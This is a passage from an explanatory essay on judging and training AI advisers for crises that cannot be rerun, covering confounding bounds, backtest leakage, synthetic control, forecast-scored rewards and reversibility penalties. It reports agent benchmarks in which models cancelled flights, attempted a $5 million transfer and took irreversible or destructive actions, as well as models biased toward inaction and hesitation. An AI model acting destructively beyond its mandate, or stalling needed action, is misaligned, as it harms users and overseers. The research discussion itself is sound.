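When analysts suspect that something is missing from the files, they can calculate a range of possible answers. The most cautious range assumes nothing about how cases would have gone under the other action. In the invented barricades, 426 of the 1,000 ended safely with the mother on the phone, and nobody knows how the 550 without her would have gone if she had spoken. If she had always spoken, the success rate could have been anywhere from 42.6% to 97.6%. If she had never spoken, it could have been anywhere from 51.2% to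 96.2%. Ranges this cautious always overlap when there are two actions to compare, so analysts can never tell from them which action is better.

Namkoong and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how much information missing from the files influenced decisions. This limit, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which that information could change the odds of choosing one action over another. A Γ of 1 means it had no influence, while a Γ of 2 means it could at most double the odds. Analysts can't calculate Γ from the files, so they have to ask the decision-makers how much they relied on unrecorded information.

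For the barricades, calls with the mother come out 1.6 percentage points ahead, judging by the files alone. The possible ranges for the two policies start to overlap once Γ exceeds about 1.3, so even a modest hidden influence makes the ranking uncertain. In this invented example, the man's voice raised the odds of putting his mother on the phone from 1:9 to 4:1, so the true Γ is 36. At that value, the success rate could be anywhere from 61% to 98% if she always speaks and from 63% to 96% if she never does, so a police chief would learn almost nothing from these figures.

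The problem grows rapidly if hidden information affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect. Suppose half of all barricaded men will surrender whatever happens, and negotiators can partly tell which ones. At each of ten points, they make an offer 59% of the time to a man who will surrender and 41% of the time to one who won't, which corresponds to a Γ of only 2. About 97% of the men who receive an offer every time surrender, compared with about 3% of those who never receive one. Importance sampling would attribute the whole difference to the offers, however many cases it used.

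Bounds are more useful when hidden information affects a single decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose doctors used unrecorded illnesses to decide whether to give antibiotics at the start, then followed standard rules. The true Γ was 5. A simple method no longer showed whether starting with antibiotics was better once it allowed for a Γ of 1.75. Their more refined method still showed this up to a Γ of 5.6, so it reached the right conclusion. They also report that beyond about ten decisions, lack of overlap makes estimation difficult in any case. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates similar bounds for tasks with no fixed end.

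Hospital incident response could sometimes resemble the antibiotics example, if a senior technician makes one judgement about whether to disconnect the wing and the team then follows a checklist. A negotiation rarely does, because nearly everything the negotiator says depends on what she hears.

Better records would help more than better formulas for analyzing them. A negotiator could note during each call what she heard and why she changed approach, and the police could keep the audio as well as the transcript. Where two responses seem equally good, such as which of two suspect machines to examine first, a hospital could choose by coin flip. Its records would then include cases of both choices, and anyone studying them would know that each choice was made by chance.

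## Can a single past crisis be used as a test?

A government close to war or a ministry facing a new disease does not have thousands of similar cases to average over, but it may have one well-documented past crisis. In a backtest, evaluators give a system only the information people had at the time, ask it to decide, and compare its answer with the historical record.

July 1914 is a good candidate because so many documents survive. On 28 June, a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 23 July, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, and by 4 August most of Europe's great powers were at war. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had to decide whether to warn Germany that Britain would fight on France's side. He did not give a clear warning until 29 July. A tester could give a system only the telegrams, newspapers and cabinet papers that had reached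 London by 24 July and ask it to advise Grey.

The record shows what followed when Grey waited, but nobody knows what would have followed if he had warned Germany at once, as the system might recommend. Giving the system a point for disagreeing with Grey because war came would be outcome bias, and giving it a point for agreeing would only reward imitation. Any current language model has also been trained on text that describes how the crisis ended.

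### When the model remembers the ending

Testers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in forecasting, where a score is easy to compute. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The simplest protection is to use events that happened after the model's training data ends. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, has a backtest with 1,907 questions about such events. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the answer was known, so the system can do research using only those pages. Tests like this quickly become unusable for newer models, which may have trained on the answers. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* used an earlier edition and excluded Claude Opus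 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing the answers.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), asking a model to ignore knowledge from after a chosen day does not work, because models can't reliably tell which knowledge that is.

Testers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after each model's cutoff, so none could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, and would have failed the check. A model legitimately knows more about the weeks just after its cutoff than about a date a year later, and the check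 can't distinguish this advantage from leakage.

Even a faint memory can distort a score. Suppose that a model's honest forecast for an event is 20% and the event happened. Its Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If a half-remembered headline moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16. Three quarters of the error has gone. Zhang and Stadie give the general formula for the share of the error that disappears:

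w × (2 − w)

where w is how far the memory moves the forecast towards the truth, from 0 to 1. In their model, leakage does the most damage where the outcome surprised forecasters at the time and many people wrote about it afterwards. That describes most famous crises.

They also offer two ways to measure the damage. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff date, on the assumption that error would rise gradually if the model were not remembering outcomes. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier. Both estimate an average over many questions, so a tester can't use either to work out how much a model's advice to Grey depended on its knowledge of the war.

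### Models that have never heard of the war

A model trained only on text written before 1914 cannot have memorized the events of the First World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes training such a model on scanned archival text. It also lists others, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 from a team of economic historians. For recent events, *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

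These models are small. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The largest models with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. If a small model that can't have learned the outcome in training forecasts an event well, the event was at least that predictable. But if the model gives Grey bad advice, the reason may be that it gives bad advice in general.

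Scans can also introduce later text into the training data. For example, a model trained on London writing from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

The choice of question can give away the answer even to a model that knows nothing about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this logical leakage. People who write questions about the past know what happened next, and they choose questions that turned out to matter. Search engines also leak information about later events, even when the tester restricts them to older pages. In one of the paper's examples, a search returned an article on how America's Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021.

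A system asked for advice on a single week in July 1914 might guess that something terrible was coming. The tester could mix in weeks from disputes that ended peacefully, such as the one Germany and Russia settled in January 1914 over a German general's command in Constantinople. A system that always recommended drastic action would then do badly.

### How historians judge what might have happened

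None of this says what Germany would have done after an earlier warning. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such claims. Here they are, applied to the claim that a British warning on 24 July would have prevented a general war:

| Criterion | Applied to Grey's warning |
|---|---|
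| Clarity: state exactly what changes and what follows | Grey warns the German ambassador on 24 July, and Germany makes Austria-Hungary accept talks before it declares war on 28 July |
| Logical consistency: the steps must fit together and fit the change | Weak, because Berlin had to believe the threat and most of the British cabinet then opposed joining a war |
| Minimal rewrite: alter as few known facts as possible | Good on its face, since Grey gives the same warning five days early |
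| Fit with theory | Mixed, because a clear threat may deter Germany but a promise of help may embolden Russia and France |
| Fit with statistics | Thin, though Germany did settle a dispute over Morocco after a British warning in 1911 |
| Projectability: the same reasoning should predict other things we can check | Good, because the German chancellor urged restraint on Vienna within hours of hearing the real warning |

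The main difficulty is that a warning Berlin would have believed probably required the cabinet to agree ten days earlier than it did, which changes far more of history than the date of one conversation. The criteria help find this kind of weakness, but they can't show what would have happened, and two incompatible claims can both meet them reasonably well.

Many historians doubt that it is worth imagining how the past could have gone differently. E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game. Richard Evans argued in *Altered Pasts* (2014) that one change would set off others that nobody can trace, and that writers tend to imagine the past they would have preferred. His worry about long chains is justified, since a story that needs five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 33% chance of being true. Tetlock agrees about the wishful thinking. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock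 on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he says that conservatives find it self-evident that the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals find it obvious that the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway.

His reply to the sceptics is that nobody can avoid counterfactuals. Anyone who calls Grey's delay a mistake, or says that it made no difference, is making a claim about how July would have gone if he had acted sooner. This seems right, and it favours keeping counterfactual chains short over avoiding counterfactuals altogether. A grader can use the criteria to mark down advice that depends on a long or inconsistent story, but the criteria don't supply a correct answer for training to reward.

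### Building a comparison from similar places

Sometimes other places did what the place in question did not. Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, combines several of them into a stand-in. The analyst gives each comparison place j a weight w_j, with no weight below zero and a total of 1, so that the weighted average matches the place of interest as closely as possible before the measure began. The estimated effect at a later time t is

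effect_t = Y_t − Σ w_j × Y_jt

where Y_t is the real result and Y_jt is the result in place j.

Suppose a province closes its schools when it has 30 cases per 100,000 people, up from 20 the week before. Over the same week, one neighbour went from 10 to 20 and another from 30 to 40, and neither closed its schools. The neighbours' average rose from 20 to 30, just as the province's rate did, so the analyst uses that average to estimate what would have happened if the province had kept its schools open. Three weeks later the neighbours have 40 and 60 cases per 100,000, an average of 50. If the province has 35, the estimate is that closing schools prevented 15 cases per 100,000. To judge whether chance could explain this, the analyst repeats the calculation for each comparison place as if it had closed its schools. If there are twenty comparison places and the province shows the largest effect,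 the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 21.

The effect of an emergency measure can be estimated from a weighted average of similar places only if those places didn't adopt the measure, weren't affected by it, and have enough earlier data to set the weights. School closures in one province may qualify. Stopping the trains between two infected cities probably won't, because it changes how many infected people reach every other city on the line. Seven days of data and forty cases are also too few to match on. The method doesn't work for Europe in 1914 or for the barricaded man, because Europe had no close equivalent and the man has no neighbours who are similar enough to him.

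Early results can be misleading even when a past crisis is a good candidate for a test. Sweden did not lock down in the spring of 2020, so Benjamin Born, Alexander Dietrich and Gernot Müller compared it with a synthetic Sweden built from European countries that did. In the first version of their paper, from May 2020, they found no systematic difference in infections. In the published version, which covered more of the year, they estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut infections by about 75% and deaths by 38%.

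If no comparison group exists, the analyst can use the place's own past to forecast what would have happened without the measure. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (2023) shows that these forecasts need only be unbiased, meaning right on average, rather than individually accurate. This helps when many places adopted the measure, because the errors cancel out, but the forecast for a single place may still be badly wrong.

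### Worlds in which the alternative can be run

Organisations draw lessons from single crises all the time, but hardly anyone has checked whether the lessons are right. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives this as the reason for a programme that tried to find out. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, had hundreds of people forecast how events in simulated worlds would have gone if something had been different. The organisers could rerun these simulations with the change made.

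One of these worlds was Civilization V, a strategy game in which empires grow, trade and fight, with the computer playing every side. Forecasters received a long report on one complete game, then answered questions such as what would have happened to the Incas if the river around their capital had been dry from the start. The organisers reran the game many times with each change and scored the forecasts against the results. Tetlock, whose team took part, told 80,000 Hours that the game resembles history because it has tangled causes, irreversible moves and chance. The teams were not allowed to use machine learning and had no way to test the changes themselves, so they knew about as little as a real analyst would.

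Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reported the first round. Tetlock's team used 30 "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments about world events. They answered 100 questions over a year, in four simulations, and finished 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. The company Raytheon BBN recruited another team from the public after testing for intelligence and open-mindedness. Its members alternated between working alone and discussing the case, and finished 0.37 standard deviations above the control group. The simulated pandemic was the hardest world to predict. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise the superforecasters also made forecasts, which one of the researchers called "way off".

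So skill at forecasting real events carried over to counterfactual questions in unfamiliar simulated worlds, and knowledge of the subject was not enough. Tetlock noticed that some expert players of the game forecast poorly. But intelligence services need the skill to carry over from simulations to history. FOCUS could not test whether it does, which Tetlock called "the really big question". The first round also compared whole teams, so it can't separate the benefit of a method from the benefit of choosing talented people.

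Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters, later helped to build a similar test for AI. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used a free game similar to Civilization and asked 30 models 4,655 yes-or-no questions about how games would continue. On these ordinary forecasts, the models' ranking had a moderate correlation (0.43) with their ranking on real-world questions. The benchmark can also copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and score forecasts for the changed world. Lee and colleagues call that part a demonstration, and they warn that skill against the game's opponents, which follow fixed rules, may not carry over to human adversaries.

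### Getting more out of one event

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that organisations can learn more from a rare event by recording more of its details and asking people with different interests to interpret it. A six-hour barricade has only one ending, but it contains hundreds of exchanges, and the barricaded man's reaction to each is evidence of how he responds to being interrupted or thanked.

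They also recommended studying events that almost happened. Airlines have very few collisions to learn from but many near-collisions. Similarly, we can learn as much from the Irish hospital and the government department that blocked the attackers in May 2021 as from the health service that did not.

But March and colleagues recognised that near misses are ambiguous. A near-collision shows that planes can come dangerously close and also that the pilots avoided each other. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people tend to be reassured by near misses. Their participants rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. In a second experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses took more risk with a simulated Mars rover. NASA had made this mistake with the space shuttle. Shuttles kept landing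 safely after pieces of insulating foam hit them, until a foam strike led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003.

The effect depends on how people describe the event. In a later study with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more cautious if the near miss reminded them of the harm that had almost occurred. A training reward also needs to account for that harm. If a night passed without damage but investigators judge that the decisions made that night carried a 30% risk of losing the patient records, 0.7 is a better reward than 1.

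A trainer can also invent variants of the event, for example by moving the ransomware to the laboratory's server or having the man's mother refuse to come. A language model can write hundreds of variants in an hour. The trainer can use them to test whether a system's advice changes when it should, but how each variant ends is still a guess, and detail makes guesses more convincing. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow reported in 2001 that experts who considered alternative endings to the Cuban missile crisis in more detail judged them more likely.

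### Forecasting what follows the action taken

One part of a past or present crisis does have a correct answer, which is what happened after the action that people actually took. A system can forecast it and training can reward the forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score:

R = −(p − y)²

The penalty for a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its actual estimate. If an event has a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for forecasting 70% and about 0.27 for forecasting 95%.

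Scoring forecasts gets around the lack of reruns because a forecast doesn't change the event, so several forecasts can be compared against one outcome. Suppose the hospital's team decides to watch, and a model makes eight separate forecasts of whether the intruder will reach another machine within the hour. Four of the forecasts are 80% and four are 40%, and the intruder does reach another machine. The rewards are −0.04 and −0.36, their mean is −0.20 and their standard deviation is 0.16, so the better forecasts score +1 and the worse ones −1.

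*FutureWorld* (2026) trains this way on live events. The system searches for evidence on questions that are still open, gives a probability, and is rewarded once the answer is known. The answer can't leak, because nobody knows it yet. The researchers saved a copy of the system after each of eight days of training, then tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Later copies were generally more accurate. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on past outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Luck may contribute, because when an event with a 70% chance happens, a forecast of 95% scores better than a forecast of 70%.

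The choice of reward also matters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news and found that adding a bonus for correct answers to the Brier score worked better than using the score alone, which gave the model little reason to guess at hard questions. These experiments mostly concern public events that the system has no part in. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested whether that model's gains carry over to expert tournaments or to betting real money.

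A developer should not use the same reward to train the choice of action, because the system would learn to prefer predictable harm. It is easy to forecast perfectly the result of an action that is certain to end in disaster, but not the result of talking to an unpredictable man.

Accurate forecasts of the action taken are also little evidence of accuracy about the alternatives. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), a team from FOCUS, tried giving more weight to forecasters who had been accurate about the game as it was actually played. The team's counterfactual forecasts got worse by 0.0019, while averaging in each person's earlier guesses improved them by 0.0066. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they give no sign that accuracy about what happened identifies the people who understand what would have happened.

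Like the epidemic simulators described earlier, two models can fit the same cases and still disagree. If the ministry keeps the schools open, a model in which children cause half of all infections may earn the same reward for forecasting weekly cases as one in which they cause a tenth, though only the first implies that closing schools would have helped a great deal. The ministry can learn more by scoring forecasts on which the two models disagree, such as how often a child is the first to fall ill in an infected household.

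## Can a system be trained to keep its options open?

It is often easier to tell whether someone can undo a step than whether the step will succeed, because the answer doesn't depend on how the case ends. The health ministry knows that it can reopen schools next month, even though it may never learn how many infections closing them would prevent. The hospital's night team can't predict how the attack will end, but it knows that wiping a disk with no backup destroys the data for good. A developer can therefore train a system to prefer steps that leave other choices open, even where nobody can score the result.

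### What counts as reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades the actions that AI agents take through software tools on a five-level scale. The scale runs from actions that only read information to actions that nobody can take back, such as sending a message to an outsider. An action counts as exactly reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

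Even with these rules, people disagree about how to rate particular tools. Sufi reviewed a sample of the 536 tools in their registry, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were more cautious, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change. Undoing a step can also cause harm. If the hospital restores last night's backup, it erases the blood results doctors have entered since.

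Everything the negotiator says at the barricade breaks the rule about outsiders, because the man cannot unhear it. A system limited to reversible steps would have to stay silent, but he would react to silence too.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model cannot make an action easier to undo after taking it. People can make it easier beforehand by building a way to undo actions into the tools or by moving irreversible steps later in the plan. If the night team copies each disk before wiping it, a mistaken wipe wastes hours, but the records survive. Making copies may be easier than training a system to identify when wiping is safe.

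### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road through the forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

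Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B₁ and B₂ are the uncertain benefits of two choices and E is an average over what might happen, then

option value = E[max(B₁, B₂)] − max(E[B₁], E[B₂])

The first term is the average result of finding out before choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now, based only on averages. The difference is never negative, because a decider can always ignore what she learns, and it is zero if waiting brings no useful information.

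Suppose the hospital could wipe all its affected servers now. Wiping is worth +10 if the attacker is still inside and −8 if he has gone. The odds are even, so wiping now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1 on average. If the team waits a day to find out, it wipes only if the attacker is there, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, minus the harm from the delay. The option value of waiting is 5 − 1 = 4, so waiting is better only if that harm is less than 4.

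The option value of 4 comes entirely from avoiding a needless wipe half the time (0.5 × 8). If a justified wipe were worth +100 instead of +10, the option value would still be 4. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) credits the economist Ben Bernanke with this "bad news principle". *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule for investors, who should commit only when deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

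A day's investigation may also give the wrong answer. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2 before subtracting the loss from delay, so the team should wait only if that loss is at most 2.2. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, the team should wipe regardless of the result and has no reason to wait.

### Putting the idea into training

A system that plans ahead with an accurate reward needs no special lesson in caution, because the −8 is already in the reward. Developers add one when they suspect that the reward leaves out something a careless action could destroy. One early method, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), subtracts a penalty for making future states unreachable:

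penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s))

R measures how easily the system can reach state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). If wiping the only copy of some records rules out 20 of 100 possible later states, the penalty is 0.20 times a weight the developer chooses. The penalty for unplugging a server is almost zero.

If the baseline for the penalty is the starting state, the system has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, even from eating their food. If the baseline is a world in which the system never acted, the system can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work. To avoid both problems, the 2018 paper compares the result of each step with the result of doing nothing at that moment.

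Nobody can list every state of a hospital network, so other methods learn what is reversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a measure that rises with changes that seldom reverse, and penalises actions that raise it. A 2021 method trains a model to predict which of two situations came first. If readable files always come before encrypted ones, the change probably can't be undone. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that such a model learns only from what its own agent has tried, so an agent that has never reconnected a hospital wing may treat disconnecting one as irreversible. The 2025 method instead keeps a running estimate of how reversible each action is, and adds a way to roll back mistakes.

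These methods need experience of returning to an earlier state, or failing to, and a one-shot task can't safely provide that outside a simulator. *POLAR* (2026) avoids this need by searching a written description of the tools for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed action. An action scores highest if it can be reversed exactly, lower if its effects can only be partly compensated for, and zero if there is no way back.

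A system that learns from records can also allow for scarce data by subtracting a margin for uncertainty, for example two standard errors, from each action's average result. Suppose one containment method worked in 9 of 10 past attacks and another in 160 of 200. The first has the higher average, 90% compared with 80%, but subtracting two standard errors lowers it to 71% and the second to 74%, so the system prefers the second. Waghmare and Sufi use a simpler rule for software tools, treating any tool missing from their registry as irreversible.

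Like the penalty for disagreement between simulators, a margin for uncertainty discourages unfamiliar actions, even a harmless trial on one spare machine. It also favours whatever past teams did most often, which in many records will be waiting and watching.

Developers can also reward a system for finding out more before it acts. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of a set of software and database tasks. Leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The researchers then trained a smaller model with a reward of +0.3 for each useful question, −0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a final bonus based on the share of missing facts it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training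 on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

Leaving the bonus aside, these rewards make a question worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. That threshold suits tasks where a simulated colleague answers at once. When the system is dealing with an intruder at three in the morning, the penalty for asking should reflect the harm the intruder can do while somebody finds the laboratory's phone number.

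OpenAI trained for a narrower kind of restraint in GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Earlier versions were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. So during training, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model was rewarded for not reverting them. The trainer could check this without knowing whether the finished program was good.

### How careful language-model agents are

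In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should act in one task in each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a conflicting record, means it should refuse or ask. The models acted correctly in 80.6% of the first kind and held back correctly in 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

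The models were no more careful when a task involved changing data. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. The test didn't distinguish permanent changes from temporary ones, so it can't show whether models treat them differently.

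Some agents mention a problem only after taking an action that can't be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studied requests that matched more than one record. In one version of the task, 63% of the final messages Qwen3.5-27B wrote after making an irreversible cancellation mentioned the other match. Newer models are not necessarily safer. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 0.019% of internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, the rate rose roughly sixfold.

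### When waiting is the irreversible step

In protective work, delay can be just as irreversible as action, though everything above treats action as the danger. While the hospital investigates, the intruder copies patient files, which can't be made secret again. An interviewer who misses an acute risk, as both models in the psychiatric study sometimes did, has taken no drastic step, but the patient may die that night. If infections double every three days, a ministry that waits a week for better figures faces about five times as many. Closure is then the more reversible choice, because the ministry can lift it later but can't get the week back.

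Pindyck makes the same point about pollution. A costly policy is hard to reverse, which favours waiting, but environmental damage is also hard to reverse, which favours acting. In his example, a government can spend $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. Waiting is better by $87 million if 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, but acting now is better by $162 million if only 1% does.

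The same calculation applies to the hospital. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker is still inside, and that if he is, he would destroy data worth D during the day. Waiting then loses D/2 on average, so it is better only if D is less than 8, the loss from a needless wipe. At even odds, the team should compare the two kinds of permanent damage directly, without giving extra weight to the damage it would cause itself.

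A penalty on drastic action adds such a weight. If the developer subtracts 12 whenever the system wipes a server, a wipe worth +10 scores −2. The system then learns never to wipe, even when certain that the attacker is there. Measuring the penalty against doing nothing makes this worse, because doing nothing then always has a penalty of zero, however much the intruder destroys.

Some models already lean towards inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked eight mostly older or smaller models about 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. For example, one version asks whether to tell a friend to put down an injured deer, which the friend won't do otherwise. The other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. Answering "no" both times would let the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so the only thing those answers consistently favour is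 not intervening. The models answered this way in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, but the researchers had selected the dilemmas in a way that made such answers more common. The paper also cites a 2025 study that found this kind of bias to be stronger in language models than in people.

This seems to contradict the finding that agents cancelled flights too readily. One possible explanation is that both kinds of model go along with whatever is already under way, whether that is a user's instruction or a friend with a gun. Trinh and colleagues also found hesitation in agents. In 82% of its tool-use failures, Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length without taking the critical step. Neither study shows that a penalty on irreversible actions caused the hesitation, but a developer who adds such a penalty to a model like this should check for hesitation.

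### Counting what inaction destroys

One reply is to give doing nothing its own share of the damage. Suppose that 100 patient records are at stake in the next hour, and that any records the team loses are ones the intruder would have left alone:

| Course | Lost through the team's action | Lost to the intruder | Penalty compared with doing nothing | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
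| Disconnect the wing | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Wipe the servers | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The penalty alone favours watching, even though disconnecting has the better total. Supporters of the penalty can answer that they meant it to accompany a reward for the task, which would credit the team with the records it saves. That is fair where such a reward exists, but here the developer turned to reversibility because it lacked a reliable one. Filling in the intruder's column also requires forecasting the attack, which removes much of the convenience of judging a step by its reversibility.

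The table also gives a reason to look for a reversible step that stops the damage while the team investigates. If disconnecting the wing for a day counts as −1.5 and keeps the attacker from doing further harm, waiting is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, well above the +1 for wiping at once. Such a step is rarely available in the barricade case, because nobody can keep the man from acting in the meantime.

A trainer can guard against passivity by borrowing from *AgentAbstain*, which pairs tasks where an agent should act with tasks where it should refuse. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, because it gets one task in every pair wrong. A hospital simulator could pair each night when wiping is a mistake with a nearly identical night when waiting is disastrous, and reward the system only if it handles both.

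### Deadlines and advance approval

A deadline limits how long a system can go on gathering information. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats defence as a problem of when to stop watching. The defender has a limited number of actions, and the thesis proves that the best strategy is to take each one when a threshold is crossed. In the hospital example, if p is the probability that the attacker is inside and c is the cost of a day's delay, wiping now beats waiting when

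p > 1 − c/8

If the loss from delay is 2, the team should wipe now only if it is more than 75% sure. If the loss is 4, the threshold falls to 50%. The team can turn this into an instruction before any attack, such as "Disconnect the wing at four o'clock unless somebody has shown by then that the attacker is gone." The team has to specify what happens when time runs out, because otherwise the deadline only leads to more waiting.

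People can also approve some drastic steps in advance, when they have time to argue about which losses are acceptable. Paramedics in many places give powerful drugs under standing orders, without phoning a doctor first. A hospital board could similarly let the system disconnect a wing whenever two servers start encrypting files, and wipe a disk once it has verified a second copy, but require a person's consent for anything else.

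Keeping options open also reduces interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary agent tasks, their most protective gate would have paused for approval 1,904 times, an average of more than 1.5 times per run. The gate caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that paused almost as often. But the replay couldn't show how long people would take to respond, or whether they would start approving every request without reading it.

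Advance approval has its own dangers. An intruder who learns that two encrypted servers trigger a disconnection can encrypt two servers to take the laboratory offline. Approved conditions also go out of date as the network changes, so somebody has to review them.

### What simulation can settle

Hospitals can test much of this without a real attack. They can use a copy of the network to measure how fast ransomware spreads, whether a saved disk restores, and how often a trained system waits too long or wipes too soon. They can also have someone try to set off the pre-approved steps. An epidemic simulator can estimate the harm from a week's delay, though only as reliably as it predicts how people will behave. Nobody can measure how much another hour of talking raises or lowers the risk at the barricade.

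The value of −8 for a needless wipe has to come from human judgment, not from a simulator. As with school days and deaths, somebody has to decide how many delayed blood tests are as bad as one lost record, and how much can be lost in an incomplete recovery before the hospital stops counting the action as reversed. Simulation can show which of these judgments matter. If a needless wipe is worth −3 instead of −8, the option value falls from 4 to 1.5, and the board can see that its choice of number changes what the system does on an ordinary night.

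People also have to decide whether causing harm is worse than allowing equal harm. Lee and colleagues call the preference for inaction a bias, and the hospital calculation above gives the two harms equal weight. Many moral philosophers and doctors think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A board that agrees can give extra weight to the system's own mistakes, but it should know how many additional losses to the intruder it is accepting by doing so.
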